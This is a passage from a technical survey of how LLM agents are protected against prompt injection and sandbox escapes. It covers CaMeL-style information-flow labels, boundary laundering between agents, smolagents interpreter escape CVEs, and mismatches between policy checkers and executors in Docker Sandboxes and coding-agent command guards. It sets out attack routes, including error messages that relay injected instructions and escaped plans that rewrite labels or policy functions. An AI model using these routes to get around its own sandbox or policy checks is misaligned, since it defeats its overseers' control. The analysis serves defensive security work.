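One repair, from Austin and Flanagan, forbids a program from changing a public variable inside a branch that depends on secret data. The interpreter stops when the program tries to make such a change, so it also stops some harmless plans. Garby and colleagues apply this rule to the conversation history. Alternatively, an interpreter that has the complete plan could examine both branches in advance and raise the label of every variable that either branch might change.

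Stopping a run still reveals up to one bit, and CaMeL's retry loop makes this leak more serious. When a plan fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another attempt, and this code has no labels. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues observe that anything that adapts the plan between attempts can extract the entire secret one bit at a time. An attacker would need influence over the planner to do this. Applying the label rules to the loop closes the channel. The implementation by Peters-Gill and colleagues closes it by not retrying.

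FIDES deliberately does not track secrets through control flow, so its confidentiality guarantee is weaker. A leak through control flow in FIDES is therefore a design limit, not an implementation bug.

Branches can also give an attacker a wide choice of actions. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched off. One task asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose the calls. Among the attacks that a fixed plan should normally stop, one succeeded this way with each of the two models they tested. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. If the arguments of a call in such a branch all come from the plan, only pc records that the file's author selected the call.

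### Exceptions and the text inside them

An exception is an error that interrupts a program, such as a failed attempt to turn words into a number. It can leak information about the data that caused it, because its text may quote that data and because whether it occurs depends on that data.

Ji and colleagues found a case in which an error message in CaMeL passed an attacker's instruction to the planner. The user had asked the agent to book a restaurant based on its rating, and an attacker had put an instruction into one of the reviews. The planner should have had the reader model extract the rating, but it wrote a line that converted the review text directly into a number. The conversion failed, and Python's error message quoted the review, including the instruction. CaMeL returned the message to the planner so that it could correct its plan. The planner followed the instruction and added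 a hotel reservation to the corrected plan, and the interpreter carried it out.

The attack depended on the planner's mistake, but label checks would have had trouble stopping the reservation. Once the planner has copied the hotel's name into the plan, the interpreter treats it as a constant from a trusted source, with no record that it came from the review.

Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL censors error messages to limit this risk, but without any formal guarantee. In the log that Ji and colleagues describe, the attacker's text still reached the planner, so either the version they ran did not censor this message or the censoring failed to remove the attacker's text. Ji and colleagues recommend ensuring that no untrusted information reaches the planner by any channel, and then checking that the implementation achieves this.

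The simplest fix is for the interpreter to report that a conversion on line 3 failed without including the text it tried to convert. This makes debugging harder, because the planner has no way to tell whether the value was empty, used a comma for the decimal point, or contained a whole review. It may need several attempts, and each one can repeat actions that earlier attempts completed, such as sending an email.

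Another repair is to give the message the combined labels of the values it quotes. The planner is not allowed to read untrusted text, so it still doesn't see the message, but the user or developer can. The reader model could also read the message and choose from a fixed list of causes, much as FIDES restricts the reader's answers. An attacker could then make the reader pick the wrong cause but could not pass on an instruction.

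In both repairs the planner still receives a signal that an error occurred, so the attacker retains some influence over whether it rewrites the plan. Garby and colleagues remove this influence in their agent, Randori. Its planner tests and corrects its program in an artificial environment where all tool results are trusted, and only then runs it on real data.

Practice runs in Randori don't raise information-flow errors, so a program can pass every practice run and still fail when a real label blocks it. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, compared with 32 for CaMeL without policies, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, because Randori's planner may also endorse untrusted data.

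Older research on information flow shows why withholding the text isn't always enough. An interpreter normally removes a condition's label from pc where the two branches rejoin, but Hriţcu and colleagues explain that an exception can jump past this point. If a program throws an exception inside a branch that depends on a secret and catches it outside, the interpreter treats the code that catches it as independent of the secret, even though that code runs only because the secret had a certain value. An exception caused by a label check also reveals something about the label, which may depend on a secret.

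One solution is to label the exception. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) describes LIO, a system that gives an exception the current label when the program throws it. Catching the exception raises the current label to match, so the code that follows is at least as restricted as the code that failed. This closes the channel, but one caught exception can leave the rest of the program too restricted to produce any public output.

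Hriţcu and colleagues instead have the programmer enclose the sensitive code in a bracket and choose the label of its result before the code runs. If anything goes wrong, the error becomes the result, with that label, and the program continues. In one version of their language, all errors pass through the program as data, called "not-a-values", and an operation that needs a proper value but receives an error returns that error. Tallam and Miller propose something similar for CaMeL, where each operation would return a structured result that contains either a value or an error.

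Each not-a-value records what caused the error, where it arose and the route it took through the program. Hriţcu and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that keeping these records does not break noninterference. An interpreter can therefore safely keep detailed debugging information as long as the label controls who reads it. This helps a developer more than it helps CaMeL's planner, because the planner must not read untrusted text.

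### Labels lost between agents

Labels exist only inside the interpreter that maintains them. When a plan saves a value to a file, writes it to a database or sends it to another program, the value usually leaves without its label. If another plan loads the value later, the interpreter has to assign a new label, which may be less restrictive than the original. The interpreter can prevent this by storing the label with the value or by treating everything that returns from outside as untrusted and secret.

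Ji and colleagues demonstrated a related weakness in IsolateGPT, a defence in which one model plans and separate models carry out the steps. Tool results aren't supposed to influence the planner, but it reads a history of earlier steps. An email could make the model that processed it repeat the attacker's text, which then entered the planner's context and influenced the next plan. Their case study covered one scenario, in which the attacker's goal was to unlock a door, and they did not measure how often the attack works.

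Multi-agent systems have the same problem with every message between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which an orchestrator delegated work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants on Slack. A malicious database entry contained an instruction to also send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

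The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never received that entry, and their plans were the same with and without it. The orchestrator's plan then inserted the summary into a message instructing the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's instruction, so its planner processed the attacker's text and added a step to email the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

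The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and values keep their labels when they move to the next agent.

They tested the repair on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, in which an orchestrator delegates work to between two and four specialised agents. Multi-CaMeL stopped the few cases of boundary laundering that had succeeded with CaMeL in each agent:

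| Configuration | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL, with labels kept across agents | 0.0% |

The 0.2% represents about nine successful attacks out of the 4,745 in that configuration, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is too few to estimate how common the problem is, especially as the attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents. The experiment with the job applicants is better evidence that the weakness is real, because it traces the attacker's text from the database to the new email. On the separate industrial tasks, Multi-CaMeL's completion rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL in each agent.

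Running CaMeL in each agent still helps. In another three-agent setup, where public data had been able to make a database agent open a private database, CaMeL stopped the attack in all five trials. To succeed, that attack has to change the plan of the agent that reads the malicious data, and CaMeL prevents this change.

Boundary laundering is a failure of composition, in which parts that are secure separately form an insecure whole. In the toy interpreter, one operation broke the propagation rule, and correcting that operation fixed the problem. In the job applicant case, each interpreter ran its own plan correctly, and each planner read only what its agent treated as the user's instruction. The mistake was to assume that whatever the user says is trusted. That assumption holds for a single agent, but the notification agent's user was another agent passing on data from a database.

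Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue that this failure can occur in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can make requests that pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. In such a hierarchy, some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, even if every agent has control-flow integrity. Changes inside a single agent cannot prevent this, so developers have to change how agents communicate.

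Coding errors can still undermine the new protocol. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the failure to label variables when a branch doesn't run. An instruction could therefore depend on a tool result without the interpreter tracking the dependency. The string-formatting fault could matter even more, because the orchestrator passed on the attacker's text by inserting a value into a string. If the interpreter they extended has that fault, its check could miss the case it was written to catch. The 0.0% result doesn't rule this out, since the planners had also been told to put such values in the separate part of the message.

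## Escapes from restricted interpreters

The interpreter runs inside an ordinary process, called the host program, which has its own files, credentials and network access. A plan should be able to use these only through its tools. The plan escapes the sandbox when it reaches a function or data in the host program that the interpreter should have withheld. The interpreter then no longer controls every step of the plan, as it still does when a wrong label misleads the policy engine about a tool call.

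CaMeL's interpreter is written in Python, the language it restricts. An interpreter built this way can use Python's strings, lists and functions instead of defining its own, which saves a lot of work but also makes escapes possible.

### Why a language is hard to restrict from inside

Suppose a plan stores the text of the meeting notes in a variable. If the interpreter uses Python's own strings, the variable holds a real object of the host program. Python objects have attributes, which are named links to other objects. A string links to its type, types link to other types, and some of the types loaded in the host program can read files or start other programs. If a plan can follow any link, it can start from a harmless string and reach a function the interpreter doesn't provide. Removing the function's name from the language doesn't prevent this, because the function is still in memory and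 the plan can reach it through other objects.

Approved libraries add more escape routes, because a library normally keeps a link to any other library it imports. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the company's agent library smolagents, warns that even Python's random-number module can lead to the module that runs operating-system commands. A developer who approves the random-number module may therefore also let the agent run those commands.

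The condition for a safe interpreter can be written compactly. Let S be the objects that the plan starts with, such as constants, tools and approved libraries, and let W be everything the interpreter must withhold. Let reach(S) be all the objects that a program can obtain from S with the operations the language permits, such as reading an attribute or calling a function. The sandbox holds if:

```
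reach(S) ∩ W = ∅
```

A restricted interpreter must ensure that no permitted sequence of operations leads to anything it withholds. This has to be true for every program the language accepts, including programs that no planner would normally write. A new version of Python or of an approved library may add links that lead to something withheld, even if nobody has changed the interpreter.

A program can do harm through some libraries without escaping the interpreter. The same tutorial says a program could use Pillow, an image library, to fill the disk with thousands of pictures. Snyk's *smolagents@1.25.0*, a security company's list of known flaws in that release, includes a similar problem with a library for web requests. Once a developer has approved the library, a program can use it to contact internal services that outsiders should not be able to reach. In both cases the program uses the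 library as intended, and a policy that covers only tool calls does not apply.

### Blocking known names or offering fixed operations

One way to restrict a language is to block a list of dangerous names. According to an older edition of the smolagents tutorial, the interpreter in an early version would not import parts with names that matched a list of dangerous patterns, even from an approved package. An attacker can get past such a list if its maintainers missed even one route to W.

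PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code and runs it, had a filter that allowed only approved libraries. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the company's red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) got past the filter by calling functions in libraries that the approved ones had imported. The flaw is CVE-2024-12366, and an outside researcher had publicly reported the initial issue in April 2023. The maintainers responded by adding a language model that judges whether code is safe and an extension that runs the code in a container, separate from the rest of the application. NVIDIA thinks attackers could bypass the language model too.

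NVIDIA concludes that filtering can never be the main protection, because a filter cannot predict everything a program will do when it runs. This argument is convincing for filters that inspect code in advance, but less so for an interpreter that checks each operation as it runs.

The alternative is to offer only a fixed set of operations, as the toy interpreter from the previous section does. None of its six operations reads an attribute, so a plan cannot get from a string to its type, and an attacker would need a bug in one of the six to escape.

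Such a bug is still possible if an operation passes its input to a more powerful function of the host program. For example, Python's built-in template formatting can look up attributes of the values it inserts. If the toy interpreter used it for `format`, whoever wrote the template could follow attributes from one object to another, which the language was supposed to prevent. The fix is to write a simpler `format` that only substitutes text.

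NCC Group, a security consultancy, similarly advises that code generated in smolagents should do little more than call tools, apply logic, calculate and handle text. It recommends that developers who want an agent to use a database or the internet write a specific tool with its own constraints instead of approving a general library.

Developers resist small languages because rich ones make agents more capable. Roucher (2026) claims in the package description for the *smolagents 1.25.0* library that agents who write their actions as code need 30% fewer steps than those that output structured lists of tool calls.

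### How the smolagents executor works

Agents built with smolagents write each action as a short Python program. By default, the local Python executor runs that program inside the host program. The tutorial describes the executor as an interpreter that Hugging Face built from scratch. It converts the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program, and executes the tree one operation at a time. It blocks any import that the developer has not approved, limits the number of operations, and raises an error for any operation it does not define.

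The executor has a fixed set of operations, but that set includes reading attributes and calling functions on real Python objects. To make these operations safe, the maintainers added checks on the results. In a post announcing one such release, Hugging Face explained that the executor now inspected every result during execution, allowing numbers, strings and lists but blocking dangerous functions and modules. The tutorial for version 1.13.0 shows the executor blocking an attempt to reach the operating-system module through the random-number module.

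Like CaMeL's interpreter, the executor runs a model's program in restricted Python, but it does not label data, and the model that writes the programs also reads what the tools return. Its flaws are therefore evidence about restricting Python, not about tracking data.

### CVE-2025-5120

Despite the checks on results, an attacker could still use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host system, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The flaw was reported in version 1.14.0 and fixed in version 1.17.0. The identifier was reserved on 23 May 2025 and the record was published on 27 July, according to GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database.

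Databases disagree on which versions are affected. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists only 1.14.0, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), which covers the same flaw and comes from the Python community's advisory database, lists every release up to 1.16.1. A developer on version 1.16 who relied on the narrower entry would not have known to upgrade.

Their severity scores also differ. The scores use CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scheme that combines ratings of how an attack works and what it harms. The GCVE record includes scores from NVD and from huntr, the bug-bounty platform that handled the report. GCVE's *GHSA-6V92-R5MX-H5FX* (2025) lists GitHub's ratings, and the Python database lists the same ratings with the resulting score.

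| Scorer | Score | Does a user have to act? | Does the harm extend beyond the flawed component? | Harm to confidentiality / integrity / availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| huntr | 7.6 | Yes | No | Low / high / low |
| GitHub | 9.9 | No | Yes | Low / high / low |
| NVD | 10.0 | No | Yes | High / high / high |

The difference between 7.6 and 9.9 comes entirely from whether the attack requires a user's action and whether the executor and the host program count as one component or two. The records don't explain either choice, but both are understandable. Someone usually has to give the agent a task before it reads hostile text, which could count as a user's action, although an agent that browses unattended doesn't need anyone to do this. The executor and the host program share a process, which favours counting them as one component. However, a restricted interpreter is meant to keep a program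 away from its host, so the higher score seems more appropriate for a plan interpreter.

NVD's rating of the harm is also more plausible than the others, since code that runs freely in the host program can read whatever that program can read. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as partial and judged that an attacker could not easily automate the attack. GCVE shows an EPSS value of 0.246 for October 2026, which is a statistical estimate of a 24.6% chance that someone will try to exploit the flaw within 30 days. That is higher than the values for about 98% of other flaws.

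The report earned a $250 reward, according to huntr's *huggingface / smolagents*. The page also lists other reports of escapes from the executor, including one from May 2025 about version 1.13.0, which were closed as duplicates or as "informative". The number of CVE records therefore doesn't show how many escapes people reported.

### CVE-2025-9959 and its incomplete repair

The fix in version 1.17.0 left another way out of the sandbox. Python reserves names that begin and end with two underscores, called "dunder" names, for special attributes and methods. Many of these expose an object's internals, including the links from a value to its type and from there to other types. *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), an advisory by JFrog, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports that the executor checked these attributes incompletely, so a program could use them to escape.

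JFrog published the advisory on 3 September 2025 with a score of 7.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) lists the same ratings that huntr gave the earlier flaw, including the requirement for user interaction. The flaw affects all versions before 1.21.0. According to the advisory, an attacker needs a prompt injection to trick the agent into writing the malicious program.

JFrog's demonstration gives a hostile program directly to the executor, with no model involved. It proves the escape works but doesn't measure how often an injected instruction would get a model to write such a program.

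The fix was available about four weeks before the advisory. The security company Aikido (2025), in an entry dated 8 August, says the patch blocks every special method that is not on an approved list. This is better than blocking a list of dangerous names, because it also blocks any special method the maintainers forgot. Hugging Face said the release improved safety but warned that the executor was still not fully isolated.

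The warning proved justified in March 2026, when NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded a code-injection flaw in a development version of 1.25.0 and classed it as an incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959. The flaw affects the parts of the executor that handle function calls, assignments that update a variable, and `with` blocks, which set something up and clean it up afterwards. In Python, all three can run an object's special methods without naming them. A check on the names a program uses can miss these calls, which may be why the fix was incomplete. The vendor did not respond to early contact about the flaw, according to the record.

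Snyk describes the same kind of problem in converting objects to text. If a program defines an object with its own conversion method, converting that object can run code on the host. Snyk lists versions 1.21.0 and later as affected and lists no fix.

An approved list therefore protects only the operations that the interpreter checks against it. Anderson's requirement that a system always invoke its reference monitor also applies within an interpreter, so every operation that can run a special method must go through the same check. One way to ensure this is to have a single function perform all attribute access and calls, so that a new language feature cannot accidentally bypass the check.

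The scores for the 2026 flaw are much lower. NVD lists 5.3 under the newest version of CVSS, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 2.1 under that version and 6.3 under the previous one. The 5.3 score is based on low ratings for all three kinds of harm. The description doesn't explain why code injection in this executor would do less harm than in 2025, so the lower score is weak evidence that the remaining gap is minor.

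### What the maintainers promise

Whether these escapes are implementation bugs depends on what the maintainers promised, and their statements have been inconsistent. The tutorial for version 1.13.0 called the executor "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be". It also described targeted attacks as unlikely, on the grounds that someone would have to have tampered with the model. This was too optimistic, because JFrog's attack needs only a prompt injection, which the tutorial itself lists as one way an agent can end up running malicious code.

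Two documents for version 1.25.0, released in May 2026, contradicted each other. Roucher's package description stated that the executor can be bypassed and "must not be used as a security boundary", while Hugging Face's technical reference, *Python code executors*, described it as "suitable for running untrusted code". An escape is therefore a design limit according to the package description but a bug according to the reference. The reference for version 1.26.0 resolves the contradiction by stating that the executor is not a security sandbox and that untrusted code belongs in a remote one.

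This is a sensible answer for smolagents, whose users can choose another executor. CaMeL's published code carries a similar disclaimer, but CaMeL cannot adopt this answer as easily because its labels and policies depend on the interpreter.

### When the planner writes the program

Restricted interpreters are older than AI agents, and their designers, like Anderson's panel, had to assume that the attacker writes the program. In an agent, a model stands between the attacker and the interpreter:

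| System | Who writes the program | What an attacker needs besides the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter shared by customers | The attacker | Nothing |
| PandasAI | A model that reads the user's question | A question that makes the model write the escape |
| smolagents | A model that reads tool results | Hostile text in a result that makes the model write the escape |
| CaMeL-style agent | A planner that reads only trusted text | A way to get text to the planner, and then a plan that contains the escape |

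NVIDIA's attack shows that the model can be a weak obstacle. The injected text got past an instruction that restricted the permitted topics, then controlled two values that the application extracted from the question, and then made the model reproduce supplied code. The team also tested the library with a stand-in for the model that always returned a hostile program, so it could examine the interpreter without having to get a real model to produce one.

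CaMeL's planner is a stronger obstacle because the attacker's text should never reach it. The smolagents tutorial lists four ways in which an agent may come to run harmful code, and separating planner from reader helps with only one of them:

- **Prompt injection.** The separation blocks this route unless another bug, such as an error message that quotes untrusted text, carries the instruction to the planner.
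- **A mistake by the model.** A planner may write harmful code while trying to help. An accidental escape seems unlikely, since the known ones take deliberate steps.
- **A compromised model.** Someone who has tampered with the planner can make it write an escape for an ordinary request.
- **A hostile user.** If an agent is open to the public, the person whose request the planner trusts may be the attacker.

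An escape works the same way whoever wrote the program, because the interpreter treats the code the same. JFrog's escape used reflection, which Tallam and Miller object to in CaMeL's version of Python. The smolagents maintainers knew the danger and checked every result, but still missed some escape routes. This doesn't prove that CaMeL has an escape too, but a reviewer should test a plan interpreter with hostile programs even if its planner is unlikely to write any.

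Designs that don't write the agent's plan as a program avoid this risk. FIDES and Progent receive one tool call at a time, as a name with arguments, so the attacker has no interpreter to escape from. The risk returns if one of their tools runs code.

An attacker who controls only values may also be able to exploit an interpreter that rebuilds complex objects from stored data. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, can run code while it loads one. Snyk lists an unfixed flaw of this type in all versions of smolagents, and notes that the maintainers closed the report as a duplicate and that it fell outside the bounty programme. Hugging Face warns about the danger in its reference, and its remote executors now default to JSON, a text format that holds only plain data. A plan interpreter should also use a plain-data format for everything its tools return, because this attack can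 work even when the planner writes an ordinary program.

### What an escape does to labels and policies

The faulty `format` operation in the toy interpreter mislabelled one sentence, and the email still went to the policy engine. After an escape, the policy engine may never receive the call. Labels, policy functions and the code that calls tools are all objects in the host program, so a plan that reaches the host program's functions can interfere with any of them. It has at least three ways to send the budget to the outsider:

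1. It can use the host program's credentials to contact the email service directly, without requesting a tool call.
2. It can change the budget's label to public and then send the email in the normal way. The policy engine approves the call, and the log shows nothing unusual.
3. It can replace the policy function for email with one that approves everything.

All three methods work however strict the policies are. In Anderson's terms, the monitor is no longer tamper-proof or guaranteed to be invoked. The damage may also outlast the program that caused it. The smolagents executor keeps its state between executions, so an interpreter with the same design could apply altered labels or policies to later steps. If several users share the host program, the attacker may reach their data too, which is why NVIDIA recommends a separate sandbox for each user.

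Running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine protects other files on the computer, but a plan that escapes the interpreter can then reach the labels, policies and credentials inside. They are safe only if they stay outside, which developers find inconvenient. In the smolagents tutorial's simple remote setup, only the generated code runs in the sandbox and the secrets stay outside, but an agent that manages other agents then fails because calling their models requires credentials. The tutorial's solution is to run all the agents inside the sandbox and pass them an access token, which any program that escapes the interpreter there could read.

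## When the checker and the executor read an action differently

A policy engine approves a description of an action, such as a tool's name and arguments, and a separate component, the executor, then carries out the action. If the two interpret the description differently, the engine can approve what it interprets as a harmless action while the executor performs a forbidden one. This can happen even when every label is correct and no plan has escaped its interpreter.

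Let r be the requested call and s the state of the system, meaning the files, settings and other facts that affect what the call does. Let check(r, s) be the action that the policy engine evaluates, and run(r, s) the action that the executor performs. If the engine checks the call in state s1 and the executor runs it in state s2, the approval covers the real action only if:

```
check(r, s1) = run(r, s2)
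```

The checker and the executor can read an action differently for two reasons. In a disagreement about meaning, they interpret the action differently even in the same state, much as British and American readers take 04/05 for different dates. In a time-of-check fault, they interpret the action the same way in any given state, but the state changes between the check and the execution. Repeating the check just before execution does not fix a disagreement about meaning. It makes a time-of-check fault harder to exploit, but some gap between the check and the execution always remains.

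The outsider in the meeting notes example controls only values, but a file name or an address may be enough to exploit either kind of fault.

### A path that leads out of its folder

Suppose the employee's assistant may read files only in the folder `/work/meetings`. The policy engine enforces this by allowing any path whose text begins with `/work/meetings/`. The outsider can edit this folder and has added a link called `archive` that redirects to `/work/finance`. The edited notes mention a file in `archive`, so the plan includes a step to read it.

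| Step | Path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine compares the text | `/work/meetings/archive/budget.txt` | Approved |
| The file system follows the link | `/work/finance/budget.txt` | The assistant reads the budget |

If the policy engine follows the link, checks where it leads, and then gives the tool the original path, the tool will follow the link again, and by then it might lead somewhere else. Giving the tool the resolved path is better, but the file system still has to look that path up. If someone replaces one of the folders in it with a link after the check, the tool still reaches the wrong location.

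The full repair looks the path up once and uses the result for both steps:

```
file = open(path)                  # follows any links, once
if location(file) is inside "/work/meetings":
    return read(file)              # the same file that was checked
refuse
```

Once a program has opened a file, it holds a reference to the file itself, so later changes to links and folders don't affect which file it reads. A tool that writes must open the file without altering it, and write only after the check has passed.

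Docker, whose software isolates programs in containers, had both versions of this fault in its products in 2026. One, CVE-2026-17106, was in a component that unpacks archives. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published flaws, the component decided where each file would land by comparing text, but then used a path resolved by the operating system. A malicious archive could therefore use links to place files anywhere the unpacking program could write. According to Docker's security announcements, the company fixed the flaw on 6 August in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, and on 10 August in its desktop product.

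The other version, CVE-2026-79994, was a time-of-check fault in the relay that connects programs in a sandbox to services on the host computer. The relay checked that a path was inside an approved folder, then used the path again to connect. Between the check and the connection, a hostile program in the sandbox could replace a folder with a link and reach a service it was not allowed to use.

Of the twelve flaws in Docker Sandboxes that stack.watch lists for 2026, four involve links that lead out of an approved folder. Two of the four affected the same copy command, three months apart. This suggests developers need one shared function for opening files safely, because fixing each command separately leaves the others exposed.

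### Names and requests with two readings

The checker and the executor can also treat server names differently. Docker Sandboxes hides login tokens in replies from certain servers so that programs in the sandbox cannot read them. It compared the servers' names case-sensitively, but the software that routed the requests ignored case. A program could therefore reach one of these servers by capitalising its name differently and, if the user completed the login, receive the tokens unhidden.

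Ignoring case everywhere would also be unsafe, so the checker should treat case the same way the executor does. Version 0.53.0 of Docker Sandboxes ignores case when it compares web paths with its network policy, and Docker tells administrators to review any rules that rely on case. Some web servers treat paths that differ only in capitalization as different pages, so a rule that allows one page could now also allow the other.

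A checker may also receive only part of the request. Docker Engine, which runs containers, can send each request to an authorisation plugin that applies an administrator's policy. *One Megabyte to Root*, by the security company Cyera, describes how Docker dropped the body of an oversized request before passing the request to the plugin. The plugin found nothing to forbid, so Docker executed the complete request, which could create a container with full control of the host. Cyera reports that this flaw, CVE-2026-34040, affected every such plugin. A better policy would not have helped, because the plugin never received the body it needed to check.

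Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) traces the flaw to Docker's fix for a 2024 bug that also let an empty request reach the plugin. That fix evidently addressed one way of producing an empty request but not the underlying disagreement between checker and executor. A check that fails closed, refusing whatever it cannot examine in full, would stop both bugs. Docker patched the newer flaw in version 29.3.1.

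Two components can attribute the same request to different accounts. Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's credentials outside the sandbox, in a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests. The proxy removed other credentials from a request only if it recognised their values. A hostile program could include an attacker's credential that the proxy didn't recognise, and some services would then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account. This could expose the data in the request to the attacker.

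### Commands that the shell rewrites

Coding agents make this problem much harder, because many of their actions are lines of text for a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell rewrites each line before running it, for example by filling in the values of variables. A guard that compares the original text with a list of dangerous commands therefore checks different text from what the shell runs.

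*GuardFall*, a June 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, examined eleven open-source agents and found that ten left this boundary open to attack. Disagreement between guard and shell explains five of the ten failures, because only five of those agents had a guard that checked command text. Of the other five, three had no such guard by default and relied on a person to approve commands, and two ran commands in a sandbox that users can switch off.

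For each guard, the researchers took the matching code from the agent's repository and gave it commands that the shell would turn into something the guard was meant to stop. The commands differed between agents, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Agent | What its guard compares | Test commands that got through |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | The original text of each part of the command | 16 of 16 |
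| Goose | The original text | 22 of 23 |
| Roo Code | Text split into words, roughly as the shell does | 4 of 18 |
| Cline, with its optional guard | Text split into words, roughly as the shell does | 2 of 13 |
| Continue | Text split into words, with further checks on what the shell would do | 0 of 21 |

The fifth guard, in the agent Hermes, compared the original text with thirty patterns and failed against every group of commands the researchers tried. More patterns would not have helped much, since the shell can produce the same command from many different texts. Cline let the two commands through when it had lists of both permitted and forbidden commands, but let eight through when it had only the forbidden list.

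Continue's guard splits a command into words as the shell does. It checks commands nested inside others and treats the outer command as at least as risky as the inner one. If the outcome depends on a value that the shell will fill in later, the guard asks the user.

According to Adversa AI's report, the guard still misses some nested commands and doesn't recognize every option that makes an ordinary program destructive. Given these gaps, Adversa AI goes too far in calling the design sound. Continue also asks for approval of many harmless commands, which encourages people to turn the requests off. In the default mode, none of 24 hostile commands ran without approval. In the command-line version's automatic mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because that mode ignores the guard's requests for approval. The other six stayed blocked because the guard forbids them outright.

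The researchers also ran complete attacks with a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the attacker's text and wrote the commands. The model refused direct requests to run a destructive command but produced the same command when the text presented it as routine project work. An attack also worked only if the agent ran commands without asking or had its sandbox off. The guards' failures come from their code and would be the same with any model, but how often an injection leads to harm depends on the model and the settings.

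Adversa AI calls the problem a dangerous convention, not a bug. That is accurate for a guard that is only supposed to refuse text matching its patterns, but the same problem is a bug in a guard that is supposed to stop commands that delete files.

A guard can also be wrong about a command that the shell runs exactly as written. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode that runs commands from an approved list without asking. The Japanese technology site @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* reports that in this mode some built-in shell commands ran without approval even when they were not on the list. Instructions hidden in a project's files could make the agent use these commands to change settings that other programs read when they start. If the user then approved a harmless-looking command, that command would run the attacker's code.

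The user approved the right text but could not see the settings that determined what it would do. In the notation above, check left out a part of s that run depends on. If the harmless command was on the approved list before the settings changed, the flaw is also a time-of-check fault.

Pillar Security, which found the flaw, reported it in August 2025. Cursor fixed it in January 2026 by requiring approval for anything its parser cannot classify. Cursor's documentation now describes the list as a best-effort measure that attackers can get around. Pillar Security recommends giving up such lists and letting agents run commands only in isolated environments.

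Isolation gives the checker less to interpret. A sandbox has to decide which files, network addresses and credentials a program may use, but it doesn't have to predict the effect of every shell command. The flaws in Docker Sandboxes show that even these narrower decisions are easy to get wrong. One flaw resembles the one in Cursor. If an agent could change a repository's settings from inside the sandbox, a Git command the user later ran on the host could start a program chosen by the agent.

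### Approvals that outlast what was approved

Months can pass between the check and the execution if software stores an approval. Docker Sandboxes supports kits, which are packages from Docker or third parties that set up an agent in its sandbox. A kit may need a credential such as an API key, the secret code that identifies a developer to a paid service. A proxy holds the real key, and the developer approves its use.

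Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw that could let a kit the developer had previously approved send the real key to an attacker. When the developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. But on later runs it checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic's, and not where the request was going, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. An attacker who could publish a malicious update to the kit could change the destination to their own server, and the proxy would send the key there without requiring new approval.

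The fault was in code shared by 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It entered the product in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the security logs did not record that the proxy had put a key into the request. An administrator investigating the theft would have found only a permitted connection.

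PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test credential and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. The attack required control of a kit's updates, so a prompt injection alone would not have been enough. But the attack would succeed even if the virtual machine worked perfectly, because the key never had to enter the sandbox.

Version 0.55.0 sends a credential only to a destination that the developer approved for it. If an approval has no recorded destination, the software treats the approval as missing and doesn't send the credential. Two weeks earlier, version 0.54.0 had made some users confirm their kit permissions again because it used stronger digests for permission checks, but the flaw remained. A digest is a short code computed from data, and it changes only when that data changes. The digest for an approval to send a credential must therefore be computed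 from data that includes the destination.

Confirmations have a similar problem when they refer to something by name. Before version 0.53.0, if a user confirmed the deletion of a sandbox and another sandbox then took over its name, Docker's tool could delete the new one. Version 0.53.0 also fixed a flaw that could make a sandbox's service reachable again after an operator had closed its network port. The tool had removed the open connection but kept the original request to publish the port, so a restart published it again.

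The gap can be short, as an older flaw in BuildKit, Docker's software for building container images, shows. Two malicious build steps that ran in parallel and shared a storage area could interfere with each other and expose files on the host. Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-23651, in January 2024. It affected only people who built a malicious project, but the attacker supplied both steps and so could try to control their timing.

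### Checking the object that will run

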